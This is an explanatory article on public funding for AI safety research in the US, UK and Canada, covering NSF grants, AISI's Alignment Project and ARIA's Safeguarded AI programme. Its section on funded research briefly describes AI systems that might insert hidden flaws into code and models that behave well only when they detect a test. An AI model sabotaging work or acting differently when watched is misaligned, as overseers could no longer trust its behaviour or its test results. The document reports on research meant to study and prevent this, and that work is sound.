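# Government research funding for AI safety and assurance

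## What public funding for AI safety is and how it reaches researchers

Government funding for AI safety pays researchers to study how artificial intelligence systems can cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of it comes through institutions that predate the field, such as the US National Science Foundation (NSF), defence research agencies and the European Union's research programmes. Newer bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also give grants. Most of these grants go to universities and non-profit laboratories, though some schemes also fund companies. Estimates of total funding depend on how funders define "safety" and on whether the figures include all money promised or only money paid out.

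### What counts as safety funding

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, failure or the pursuit of aims their makers did not intend. Funders disagree about which systems this covers. NSF awarded Augusta University $270,913 for its part in *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, a project that runs from December 2023 to November 2026 and tests its methods on small-scale autonomous vehicles. NSF treats this work as AI safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) covers only general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, and leaves out self-driving cars and other narrow systems, so a count based on its scope would exclude the Augusta grant. The NSF call behind that grant, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*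 (2023), excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, while misuse and attack are a large part of the Singapore agenda.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers and users intend. Many funders treat it as a branch of safety. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) disputes this on engineering grounds, arguing that meeting the builders' intent is a requirement, and that a system can meet its requirements and still hurt people. In practice, the same work can carry different labels. Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, researchers at the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), hold grants under the Alignment Project, an international fund that AISI leads, so any tally of alignment money would include them. Amii (2026) introduced the same two projects as work on the "trustworthiness and security" of advanced AI.

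Many public funders use the broader label "trustworthy AI", which covers fairness, privacy, explanation and robustness as well as safety. Kong's and Jiang's grants fit it easily. So would a hypothetical grant to make a bank's lending model explain why it refuses loans, though a strict count of research on serious harm would probably exclude that grant.

Assurance means producing evidence, such as tests, proofs or audits, that a system will behave acceptably in a stated use. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* also treats communicating that evidence as part of assurance. In the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), ministers announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, which is meant to produce new ways of identifying and addressing the risks of highly capable AI. The fund is also industrial policy. The government counted 524 companies in the British assurance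 market in the roadmap, and it hopes they will find many more customers. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of national AI policies, lists the fund under support for "AI diffusion in firms", so someone searching the catalogue for safety research could easily miss it.

### Why governments pay

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can shut others out. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI safety. A company that invests in safety pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, and its rivals can wait for the result. As a hypothetical example, if a new way of detecting deception in AI models cost £3 million to develop and was worth £1 million to each of ten companies, no single company would pay for it, even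 though it would be worth £10 million in all. Governments are also tempted to wait for one another, but Blomquist and colleagues point out that a large state may gain enough from safety to fund it regardless of what others do.

Harm to outsiders widens the gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a system that generates intimate images of people without their consent, which harms the victims in ways the developer doesn't pay for. Competition may make matters worse. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn modelled a race to build AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, each firm in the model devotes a smaller share of its resources to safety as more firms enter. That result depends on the assumption that coming first is enormously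 valuable, as several of the companies' leaders say it is for them.

AI companies already have commercial reasons to pay for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. These firms suffer when the model makes mistakes, as a travel agency would if its chatbot gave customers bad legal advice. Each firm's cost per unit of output is a + b/nᵝ, where n is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the penalty for imperfect training and β determines how quickly more data reduces that penalty. Safety data therefore saves the firms money, and the supplier can recover some of the saving through its fees even if it isn't liable for accidents. The competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit,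 but the supplier may invest too little because it does not receive the full value of what it provides. The analysis covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks.

The commercial motive for safety research seems weakest where the potential damage is greatest. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) distinguishes frequent failures from rare ones. A company that stopped its chatbot from inventing facts would win customers, so competition pays for that research. Research to prevent a rare catastrophe doesn't bring such a reliable advantage. The paper also cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning experts wanted society to give safety research more priority, though a survey of researchers is weak evidence about how much to spend. Its better argument is that exploratory science has early costs and results that competitors can copy, which is the usual reason for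 public research grants in any field.

Companies do publish safety work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five leading AI companies and six US universities, and found that the companies increasingly concentrate on alignment and pre-release testing. But it also describes companies keeping more of their findings internal, and findings kept inside one company are not a public good. The case for public money is therefore strongest for research on rare, severe harms and for basic work that others can use freely, and much weaker for making products reliable. This case does not show that grants are always the best remedy, since liability rules or compulsory insurance might also push companies to spend more.

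### From budget to final report

A US grant begins with the president's budget request, normally due in February for the financial year that starts in October. Congress then sets the funding, often months late. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Grants-in-Aid Administration* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of law. An authorising act creates the legal basis for a programme, and an appropriation, usually a separate act, lets the agency spend a given sum in a given period. Congress rarely sets a figure for a topic as narrow as AI safety, so the agency's managers generally decide how much of their appropriation goes to it.

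One grant from the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme shows the later steps. NSF posted the call on 27 February 2023 and planned to spend $20 million over two years, funding about nine projects a year. Applicants had until 26 May to write up to 15 pages. They had to say what safety meant for their system, under what conditions it would hold and how they would check it. NSF would return a proposal unread if it lacked a required section.

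A program officer at the National Science Foundation (NSF) chooses the reviewers for a proposal, usually three to ten experts from outside the agency. The officer weighs their ratings and makes a recommendation to a division director, who accepts or rejects it. NSF tries to give applicants an answer within six months of the deadline. The director's approval does not commit any money. A grants and agreements officer must first check the budget and the business side of the proposal, and only that officer can sign the award. Researchers who hire staff before then do so at their own risk.

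Under this call, NSF awarded Arizona State University $750,000 for *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems*. The grant began on 1 October 2023, about four months after the call's deadline, and runs until 30 September 2027. Universities usually draw grant money as they incur costs, so most of the payments come long after the award. The lead researcher must send NSF a report each year. A final report and a public summary are due within 120 days of the grant's end, which is January 2028, almost five years after the call. If a report is missing, NSF holds up further payments and any other proposals the researchers have pending. An institution that spends $1 million or more of federal grant money in a year must also submit an audit.

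Other funders move faster. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* set a timetable of less than four months from the opening of applications to a decision, with a short first application that the fund's staff would judge within a week.

### Who chooses the projects

NSF uses peer review, in which other researchers rank proposals. This brings in several independent opinions and makes favouritism harder, but it is slow, and an unusual idea can fail because reviewers disagree about it. In December 2025, facing a backlog after a 43-day government shutdown, NSF cut the minimum number of reviews per full proposal from three to two and planned to let program officers recommend awards without a panel discussion (NSF, 2025). The agency was also losing staff, and by February 2026 it had 65 per cent of the number it had employed a year earlier (Cobb, 2026, *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring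 and Changes to Merit Review*).

In the programme director model, one expert defines a problem, picks the teams, steers them and stops the projects that disappoint. The US defence research agency DARPA made the approach famous, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) uses it for its Safeguarded AI programme. A director can back a connected set of risky projects that a panel might never assemble. But the programme depends on one person's judgement, and a change of director can change it.

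The European Union often funds consortia instead. Collaborative projects normally require at least three independent organisations from three different countries, and outside experts score the joint proposal. This spreads skills and money across borders, but the partners must agree on a plan before they apply and then divide the work, so the arrangement suits large projects better than a small team with one specific question.

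A pooled fund combines money from governments, companies and charities. Contributors' control over the grants varies. Two philanthropic bodies, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, helped to pay for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. They could observe the reviews and read the project reports, but NSF alone chose the winners and barred both bodies' employees from taking part in proposals. Partners in the Alignment Project can pay for particular grants. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, supported four Canadian projects with up to $165,000 a year each (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Pooling lets a small funder share the cost of finding good applicants, but it can also give a company some influence over research on its own products.

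### Grants, contracts and other transactions

The legal form of the payment affects what a researcher is free to do. Under US law, an agency uses a grant when it wants to support a public purpose and does not expect to be closely involved in the work. If it does expect close involvement, it uses a cooperative agreement. It uses a procurement contract to buy something for the government's own use. The University of Pittsburgh warns its staff that contracts carry strict terms, frequent reporting and a duty to deliver on time and on budget. A team with a grant to study why a model misleads its users is therefore freer to follow an unexpected result than a team under contract to deliver a testing tool.

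"Other transactions" are agreements exempt from most of the standard rules for grants and contracts. An agency needs specific authority from Congress to use them, and it negotiates terms such as payment milestones and the ownership of inventions case by case. Defence agencies use them mainly for research and prototypes, often to attract companies that would refuse ordinary government terms. They matter for AI because, according to the Congressional Research Service, for-profit businesses cannot apply for most federal grants. Their flexibility makes them less transparent, since outsiders have fewer standard terms to judge a deal against.

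### Announced, awarded and spent money

Announced money is what a government promises, awarded money is what it commits to named projects, and spent money is what it pays out. US budget documents call awarded money an obligation and spent money an outlay. The three amounts can differ widely for the same programme.

| End of year | Announced | Awarded so far | Spent on research so far |
|---|---|---|---|
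| 1 | £10.0m | £0 | £0 |
| 2 | £10.0m | £6.0m | £1.2m |
| 3 | £10.0m | £8.5m | £3.9m |
| 4 | £10.0m | £8.2m | £6.6m |
| 5 | £10.0m | £8.2m | £7.9m |

In year 1 a minister announces a £10 million programme, and officials reserve £1 million of it for staff and reviewing. In year 2 they sign twelve grants of £500,000. At the end of that year, the programme's size could accurately be given as £10 million announced, £6 million awarded or £1.2 million spent. A second round adds five more grants, and £500,000 goes back to the treasury because the remaining proposals are too weak. During year 4 a lead researcher leaves for a company, and the fund cancels the unpaid £300,000 of that grant. Another £300,000 goes unclaimed because a university cannot fill a post.

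Real programmes are as easy to misread. The £11 million British assurance fund was due to open its first round in spring 2026, but the OECD entry, updated that July, still described money that the fund "will issue" and listed no awards. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* described £27 million for the Alignment Project that would "be made available", whereas AISI describes more than £27 million as already awarded. CIFAR announced its $1 million contribution to pooled funding separately, so anyone adding up national announcements may count the same grants twice.

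## The UK AI Security Institute's grants and the Alignment Project

AISI is a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and is best known for testing powerful AI models. In May 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it announced the first of three grant programmes for outside researchers. The third, the Alignment Project, is by far the largest and combines British public money with contributions from foreign governments, charities and AI companies.

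### Two small programmes

The Systemic AI Safety Grants funded research on harm that arises from how AI systems interact with society. For example, if ten banks used the same AI model to manage their investments, each copy could work as intended, yet all ten could sell the same shares at once and cause a crash. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page lists financial markets, healthcare and energy grids as areas where such failures could do serious damage. The institute selected 20 projects for seed grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total.

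The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025 with £5 million for research on problems such as the misuse of AI, the failure of critical systems and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The UK government promoted it as a way to strengthen national security and raise public confidence in AI, which ministers hoped would lead more people to use the technology. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £200,000, so the fund could support between 25 and 100 projects. Universities and non-profit organisations in any country could apply, and AISI asked for research that would not happen without the money.

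The Challenge Fund was quick by the standards of public research funding. AISI aimed to judge a short first application within two to four weeks, spend about two weeks helping shortlisted teams improve their plans, and decide within four weeks of receiving the full application. The Alignment Project kept this two-stage design, and AISI encouraged researchers it had rejected under the two earlier schemes to apply to it.

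### Who pays, who advises and who selects

The UK government announced the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, with a little over £15 million in funding. The founding partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR, which manages that institute's grants. Two British public bodies also joined, ARIA and UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder. The private partners were Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, the AI company Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business.

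The partners contribute different things. AWS offered up to £5 million in credits, which researchers can spend on its computers but not on salaries. Credits matter because experiments on large AI models cost more than most university groups can afford. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic would provide computing resources too. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) described Canada's contribution, up to $1 million from CIFAR, as money specifically for Canadian research, and listed the AWS credits as an addition to the £15 million. AISI's announcements contain no full breakdown by funder, so it is unclear how much of the total came from taxpayers.

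Universities and non-profits normally get grants, while companies may instead get venture capital from private investors, who take a share of the business in return. A start-up that accepts venture capital has to satisfy owners who will eventually want a profit.

Seven outside experts advise the fund. They include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, both Turing Award winners, and Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research. AISI says their role is to guide the project's direction and research focus.

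AISI runs the selection itself. Its *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* requires each team to first submit an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the expected results and timetable, and 200 on the budget. AISI experts known as research sponsors judge these on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver, and a proposal must pass on all five. Each shortlisted team then spends three or four weeks developing a full application with a sponsor's help.

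This help creates a risk of favouritism, because a sponsor may come to want "their" team to win. AISI therefore keeps sponsors off the panel that assesses the full applications (AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025). The panel makes recommendations, and a selection board decides.

The terms suit some grant recipients better than others. AISI pays monthly in arrears, after a team has reported on its progress. A large university can easily cover a month of salaries while it waits, but a small non-profit may struggle, and AISI considers advance payments only in exceptional cases. AISI also recommended that projects it funds directly last four to six months, compared with six to 24 months for the fund as a whole. When applicants objected that hiring a researcher can take months, AISI agreed that they could include the delay in their plans.

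### The first round

The fund grew by 80 per cent before it announced any winners. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, published in February 2026, the AI Security Institute reported £12 million of new money, which brought the total to £27 million. The new partners were OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, almost half the increase and about a fifth of the new total.

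AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and funded 60, a success rate of at most 7.5 per cent. Most rejections came at the first stage, when AISI shortlisted 101 applications, about one in eight. It then funded 59 per cent of the shortlist.

The fund's staff therefore made their most important choices based on a few pages. Judging 800 applications in the planned week would have meant more than 100 a day. AISI planned to notify the winners by 19 November 2025 but did not announce them publicly until three months later. Rejected applicants received no individual feedback. That was understandable given the numbers, but the fund had set out to attract people who had never worked on alignment, who were the most likely to need an explanation.

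The winners came from only eight countries, according to the UK government, so institutions in at least 34 countries applied without success. Without a count of applications from each country, it is unclear whether this reflects a concentration of strong candidates, a preference for well-known institutions, or many countries sending only one or two proposals each.

The £27 million spread across 60 projects averages £450,000 each. If the total includes the full £5 million of computing credits, the remaining £22 million gives an average cash grant of about £370,000. Either figure is well above the £200,000 ceiling of the two earlier programmes, and enough to employ several researchers rather than one.

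The £27 million is a lot of money for a field this small. Even the original £15 million (about $20 million) was more than Open Philanthropy, then the largest charitable funder in the area, spent on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, which was roughly $12 million by Transformer's count. Transformer disclosed that Open Philanthropy was its main funder.

### What the fund pays researchers to study

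The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* starts from two questions. One is how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to, which researchers usually call control. The other is how to build systems that don't try in the first place, which is alignment in the narrower sense. Suppose a company uses an AI system to write software and worries that it might insert hidden flaws. A control researcher might design a second system to inspect every change before anyone runs it. An alignment researcher would look for a way to train the first system to have no tendency to sabotage the code.

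AISI divided the agenda into academic disciplines, ordered roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, so that specialists could go straight to problems in their own field. Some disciplines have a less obvious connection to AI safety, such as computational complexity theory, which includes the study of how a weak computer can check the results of a much stronger one. People will face a similar difficulty if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The agenda is also open to non-technical work and to proposals on problems it does not list.

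One funded project applies mechanism design, a field of economics that studies how to write rules so that people pursuing their own interests still produce a good result. A well-designed auction, for instance, gives bidders a reason to reveal what an item is worth to them. The team, which includes Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, will model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time and what trade-offs follow. It will also study "memory design", the developer's choice of what an AI system remembers from one task to the next. Economists have had little reason to study this choice, because human institutions can't decide what people remember. A system that remembers nothing may be less useful, but it may also be less able to carry out a harmful plan in several steps.

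Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are applying ideas from physics to the training of AI models. During training, a procedure called an optimiser repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its performance. Many different settings of those numbers can perform equally well in training, and it is hard to predict which of them an ordinary optimiser will reach. This matters for safety because two models with the same test scores might behave differently in a new situation. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative optimiser called Energy Conserving Descent, which treats training like the motion of a particle that never loses energy. Its behaviour follows a known probability distribution, so researchers can calculate how likely it is to end up in a given region of settings. The project will test the method at larger scale and examine whether it can steer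 training away from simple but misaligned solutions. Steering is probably the harder part, because researchers may be able to predict where training will end without being able to recognise which results are safe.

Computer scientists at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, are studying test awareness, which is a model's ability to detect that someone is testing it. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its results are of little use for predicting how it will act in ordinary use. Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping lead the project, and the grant pays for five full-time researchers for two years. The team plans to develop ways to measure test awareness and to reduce it by intervening in a model's internal workings. It will also publish recipes for training "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to behave badly so they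 can study the behaviour. The results will be open to everyone, including AI companies, because test awareness could distort their own safety tests.

Bei Jiang's smaller project in Canada fits the economic case for public funding especially well because it deals with failures too rare for ordinary testing to catch. According to Amii, her approach adapts statistical tools from other fields that deal with rare events. The grant covers one year and can be extended for a second.

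### Can AI companies pay without influencing the research?

OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon all sell access to AI models, so they are helping to pay for research on the risks of their own products. A good argument for letting them is that companies that create a risk should bear some of the cost of reducing it, and that a public fund can direct their money to work that competitors and governments can use too. But a fund that relies on such companies may start to avoid projects that would embarrass them, even if nobody asks it to.

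OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's grant does not influence the selection process and only allows AISI to fund more of the proposals it has already vetted. The dates support this, since AISI published its agenda and rules in July 2025 and closed applications that September, five months before it announced OpenAI's contribution. OpenAI also said it wants research it does not control because its own teams concentrate on methods that fit its products and plans, while outside researchers can pursue different ideas in case those methods stop working as AI improves.

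The fund's written rules give less protection than OpenAI's promise. Under the application guidance, each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria", with no exception for companies. A company could therefore use its own scores to decide which projects its money supports. It could not veto a project, since another partner could still pay for it. The guidance is still a weaker safeguard than NSF's rule for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which gave the contributing charities no say in choosing the winners.

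Some of the advisers have outside interests. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on OpenAI's board, and Sydney Levine is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the 60 grants. LawZero is building Scientist AI, a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The checker's training discourages it from pursuing its own goals. Bengio is among the most cited researchers in the field, and the project might well have won under any process. Under AISI's rules, it must take account of conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, and the advisers have no formal vote. But the rules do not name the selection board's members, so outsiders cannot check who took part in which decision.

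Publication is another weak point. When asked whether researchers would need approval to publish, the AI Security Institute said that any restrictions would depend on the project and its funding source, and advised applicants to check with the funder before releasing results. This answer mainly concerned projects with venture capital, which may involve commercial secrets. Still, the rules could easily have included a general right to publish, which would have removed the worry that a company could delay an unwelcome finding.

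Nothing in the list of winners suggests that companies have kept awkward subjects out. For example, the Tübingen project could cast doubt on the tests that AI developers use to show that their models are safe. But the list is limited evidence because it excludes proposals that failed or that researchers never wrote.

Critics have also questioned how much the companies' support is worth. The technology news site DIGIT called £27 million "a rounding error" beside the sums going into AI development, and noted that OpenAI was close to a deal valuing it at $850 billion. OpenAI's $7.5 million is less than a thousandth of one per cent of that, though the comparison exaggerates the disparity because a valuation is not available cash. Still, OpenAI could stop contributing with little effect on its own finances, while the Alignment Project would lose about a fifth of its funding. This imbalance gives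 AISI a reason to keep the company happy, whatever the rules on selection.

### The second round and the October 2026 package

AISI and government ministers announced in February 2026 that a second round would open that summer. By August, the UK government was telling researchers on the project's website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although AISI expected to offer other academic grants. This left unsuccessful first-round applicants, whom AISI had invited to revise their proposals and try again, with no round to enter.

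AISI did not explain the change on the website, but a lack of money is one possible reason. The growth in the fund had paid for more projects from the original applicants. AISI awarded the whole £27 million in that first round, so a second would have needed new contributions.

Staff departures may also have played a part. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and two members of its alignment team helped to found Resolution, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, which has since announced a $160M grant from Coefficient Giving. More of the team planned to follow. The team had run the Alignment Project, which depended on expert staff to judge applications and advise the winners. Resolution's founders did not link their move to the second round, so the connection is only a plausible guess.

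In October 2026 the government announced a package of about £600 million, mostly for defence against threats to health and security from AI. It included an extra £120 million for AISI, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). That is a 50% increase on the £240 million the government had already allocated to the institute in its 2025 review of departmental budgets, as reported in Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

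In the published details, the government has not committed any of the £120 million to outside grants. Reuters lists it as a single sum for the institute. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in Hürriyet Daily News, also describes it as an investment in AISI, which tests powerful models before their release. AISI could spend all of it on its own staff and computers, or it could use less than a quarter of it to repeat the first round of the Alignment Project at full size, including the share that partners paid.

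Other parts of the package might fund outside researchers, but they have different aims. The largest share goes to biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens. Another £130 million is for cyber defence. The package also includes £60 million for AI research and procurement contracts, which Reuters does not describe as safety funding, and £23 million for research on the economic impact of AI.

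Companies are also contributing to this package. OpenAI and Anthropic offered the biosecurity programme up to £200 million in credits for using their models, more than seven times the Alignment Project's total funding. A credit costs a company only what it spends on running the model, which may be much less than the advertised price, so the offer is probably worth less to the public than £200 million in cash. The credits also tie researchers who accept them to the two companies' products.

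### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

The government's interest in AI as a national security matter predates the October package. In November 2024 it announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research, with about £8 million in initial funding. Markson (2024), in *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research*, reported that the laboratory was meant to assess AI's impact on national security and help Britain stay ahead of hostile states that use the technology. AISI is a partner, along with the intelligence agency GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre, the defence ministry's research laboratory, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast.

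The government named the laboratory's main partners at the start, whereas anyone at an eligible organisation could apply to the Alignment Project. The laboratory also has a narrower subject than AISI's grant programmes. It focuses more on adversaries who attack AI systems or use them as weapons than on systems that go wrong by themselves. Brian Sims, writing in *Security Matters*, put the first payment at £8.22 million and described the funding model as "catalytic", meaning that the government hopes its money will attract further investment from industry.

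## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds risky research in the hope of large breakthroughs. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It funds mathematicians, computer scientists and companies to find ways to prove that systems that AI controls or software that AI writes will behave safely. The programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives the budget as £59 million, more than twice that of the Alignment Project. Since autumn 2025, ARIA has cancelled large parts of the original plan and made cybersecurity the programme's main application.

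### How ARIA chooses and stops projects

ARIA was patterned on DARPA (Times Higher Education, *Former Darpa official named new Aria chief executive*, 2025) and uses the same programme director model. Each director publishes a thesis that describes a worthwhile capability and the research that might produce it, then invites proposals for each part. The capability should be one that nobody is likely to achieve without ARIA's help. Directors serve for a limited time, and ARIA (2026) argues that this forces them to cut projects that aren't working and put more into promising ones.

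The grant terms give directors regular chances to intervene. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listed one set of software grants for projects of 27 to 30 months, with a "go/no-go" decision after 12 months. Teams on the newer cybersecurity projects must agree a new target with ARIA's staff every eight weeks.

ARIA's main evidence that this approach suits research on mathematical proof is HACMS, a DARPA programme that ran from 2012 to 2017. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Nora Ammann, who now directs Safeguarded AI, recalls that expert attackers could not break the flight-control software HACMS produced, including some for a manned helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026. One success, picked by people with a stake in the approach, can't show how often director-led programmes fail. HACMS also built on earlier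 research, using seL4, an operating system core whose developers had published a proof of its correctness in 2009. It is therefore good evidence that a director can turn existing mathematics into working systems, but much weaker evidence that a director can bring about the new mathematics that Safeguarded AI's theory grants pay for.

### The original scheme, applied to a power grid

The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad. According to *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis Ammann published in May 2026, he originally wanted to show that the most advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

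The scheme has four parts: a mathematical model of the world, a written safety specification, an AI that proposes a controller, and a checker that accepts the controller only if it comes with a proof. One intended use was balancing an electricity grid. The British grid runs at 50 hertz (Hz). Its frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. Suppose an AI system has to keep the frequency steady by charging and discharging batteries. The example below uses hypothetical numbers and is far simpler than a real grid.

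The world model predicts how the frequency changes from one second to the next. Let x be the difference between the current frequency and 50 Hz, u the power the batteries supply in megawatts (MW), and w the unpredictable gap between all other supply and demand. One second later, the difference will be x + (u + w)/10,000. A shortfall of 1,000 MW therefore lowers the frequency by 0.1 Hz each second if the batteries supply no power. The model also includes an upper limit of one in a million on the probability that w goes beyond 1,000 MW in either direction in any given hour.

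The specification defines acceptable behaviour. Here, the frequency must stay within 0.2 Hz of its target, with at most a 1 per cent chance of failure in a year.

The AI then proposes a rule for the batteries, u = −5,000x, so they supply 500 MW if the frequency is 0.1 Hz too low. Putting this rule into the model gives a new difference of 0.5x + w/10,000.

The proof first shows that only an unusually large imbalance can push x beyond 0.2 Hz. If x starts within 0.2 Hz, the two terms are each at most 0.1, so x is still within 0.2 Hz a second later, and the same argument applies to every second after that. A year has 8,760 hours, so the chance of such an imbalance in a year is at most 8,760 in a million, or about 0.9 per cent. Because the checker verifies the arithmetic, nobody has to trust the AI or know how it found its answer. The checker accepts this rule, but it would have rejected it if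 the specification had allowed only a 0.5 per cent chance, and the AI would have needed a better rule or a tighter proof.

A real controller might be a neural network that responds to thousands of measurements, and Ammann accepts that directly proving it safe may not be feasible. The alternative is a neural certificate, a second network that serves the same purpose as the 0.2 Hz boundary in the example. Finding a suitable certificate is hard, but checking one is much easier. Ammann also allows for specifications that compare the AI with doing nothing, so that a controller doesn't fail the test because of a storm that would have cut off the power anyway. Once the system is running, a monitor can compare its measurements with the model's predictions and switch to a simpler backup controller if they differ.

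### Who received the money

Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. The theory page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 projects on the languages in which people and AI systems could write models, specifications and proofs. Mirco Giacobbe's project at the University of Birmingham is about supermartingale certificates, which handle random disturbances better than the crude sum in the grid example. If researchers find a quantity that is never negative, starts at 1, never rises on average and reaches 100 whenever the grid fails, then the chance that the grid ever fails is at most 1 in 100, however long it runs.

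Three of the theory projects are at Oxford and together received just over £1 million, according to the University of Oxford's *ARIA-funded research projects set to facilitate advancements in AI*. ARIA marks seven of the 22 projects as closed. Some of these may have finished, so the number is a poor measure of how readily ARIA's directors cancel projects.

The programme budgeted £14.2 million for three to six teams to build the software that stores and checks proofs, and the interfaces for using it. Other grants went to social scientists, lawyers and economists working on how the public could govern such systems.

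The applications teams looked for places to use the scheme. HASH, a start-up, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how medicines reach patients. At Oxford, Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker set out to test AI products that automate business processes. According to the University of Oxford (2025), they would compare these products with safety benchmarks using PRISM, a program that calculates how likely a modelled system is to reach a given outcome.

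### Why ARIA cancelled the £18 million award

The machine-learning area was to supply the AI that proposes controllers and proofs. ARIA planned to give the whole £18 million to one organisation and set a deadline of 1 October 2025. The winner had to be a non-profit with unusually strong governance and security, because the technology could be dangerous if handled carelessly. Earlier that year, ARIA (2025) had offered up to five teams funding for one or two full-time staff to spend three and a half months writing a full proposal. Other teams could apply without that funding.

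Shortly before the deadline, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, he recalls that the agency's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realised this was possible, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

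Dalrymple's reason was the speed of AI progress. Each of the last four or five leading models had exceeded his expectations, and he now thought companies would soon develop many of the capabilities the grant was meant to produce. That is a good reason under ARIA's own test, since public money adds little if it pays for something that is about to exist anyway. But the grant would also have funded a non-profit with strict safeguards to look after the technology, which commercial progress was much less likely to provide. He did not discuss that loss in the interview.

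ARIA later dropped the second round of applications grants, which would have applied the scheme to physical systems such as energy networks. First-round teams could finish their projects, and a few might get extensions. The agency explained that it had hoped to offer a safer way to use powerful AI than an ordinary chatbot, while the riskiest models might not have been openly available. Faster progress had disproved that assumption. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. This change is more fundamental than the loss of the £18 million award, because a gatekeeper offers no protection against someone who can use an equally powerful model without one.

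### The new thesis and the cybersecurity grants

Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, took over from Dalrymple in spring 2026. Dalrymple had been director for almost three years and became a technical adviser. Ammann's thesis starts from a different problem, which is that AI can now write software much faster than people can check it. She wants groups of AI agents to write software along with proofs that it does what it should, and she moved the £18 million into the tools they would need.

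One of these tools is a common mathematical language for many kinds of system, from computer chips to epidemics. Ammann compares the ambition to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the basis of most modern databases. Another is a store of facts that would accept a new entry only with a valid proof, so that thousands of agents could build on one another's work without copying mistakes. The thesis also covers ways for people to inspect the results and methods for deciding fairly how much risk is acceptable.

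The labour required has long been the main obstacle to this kind of verification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, puts the effort behind seL4 at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or fewer than two lines per person per working day. AI could reduce that effort. In a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, general-purpose models produced verified code for 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, but only 27 per cent in Lean, a language widely used for mathematical proofs. Models have improved considerably since then.

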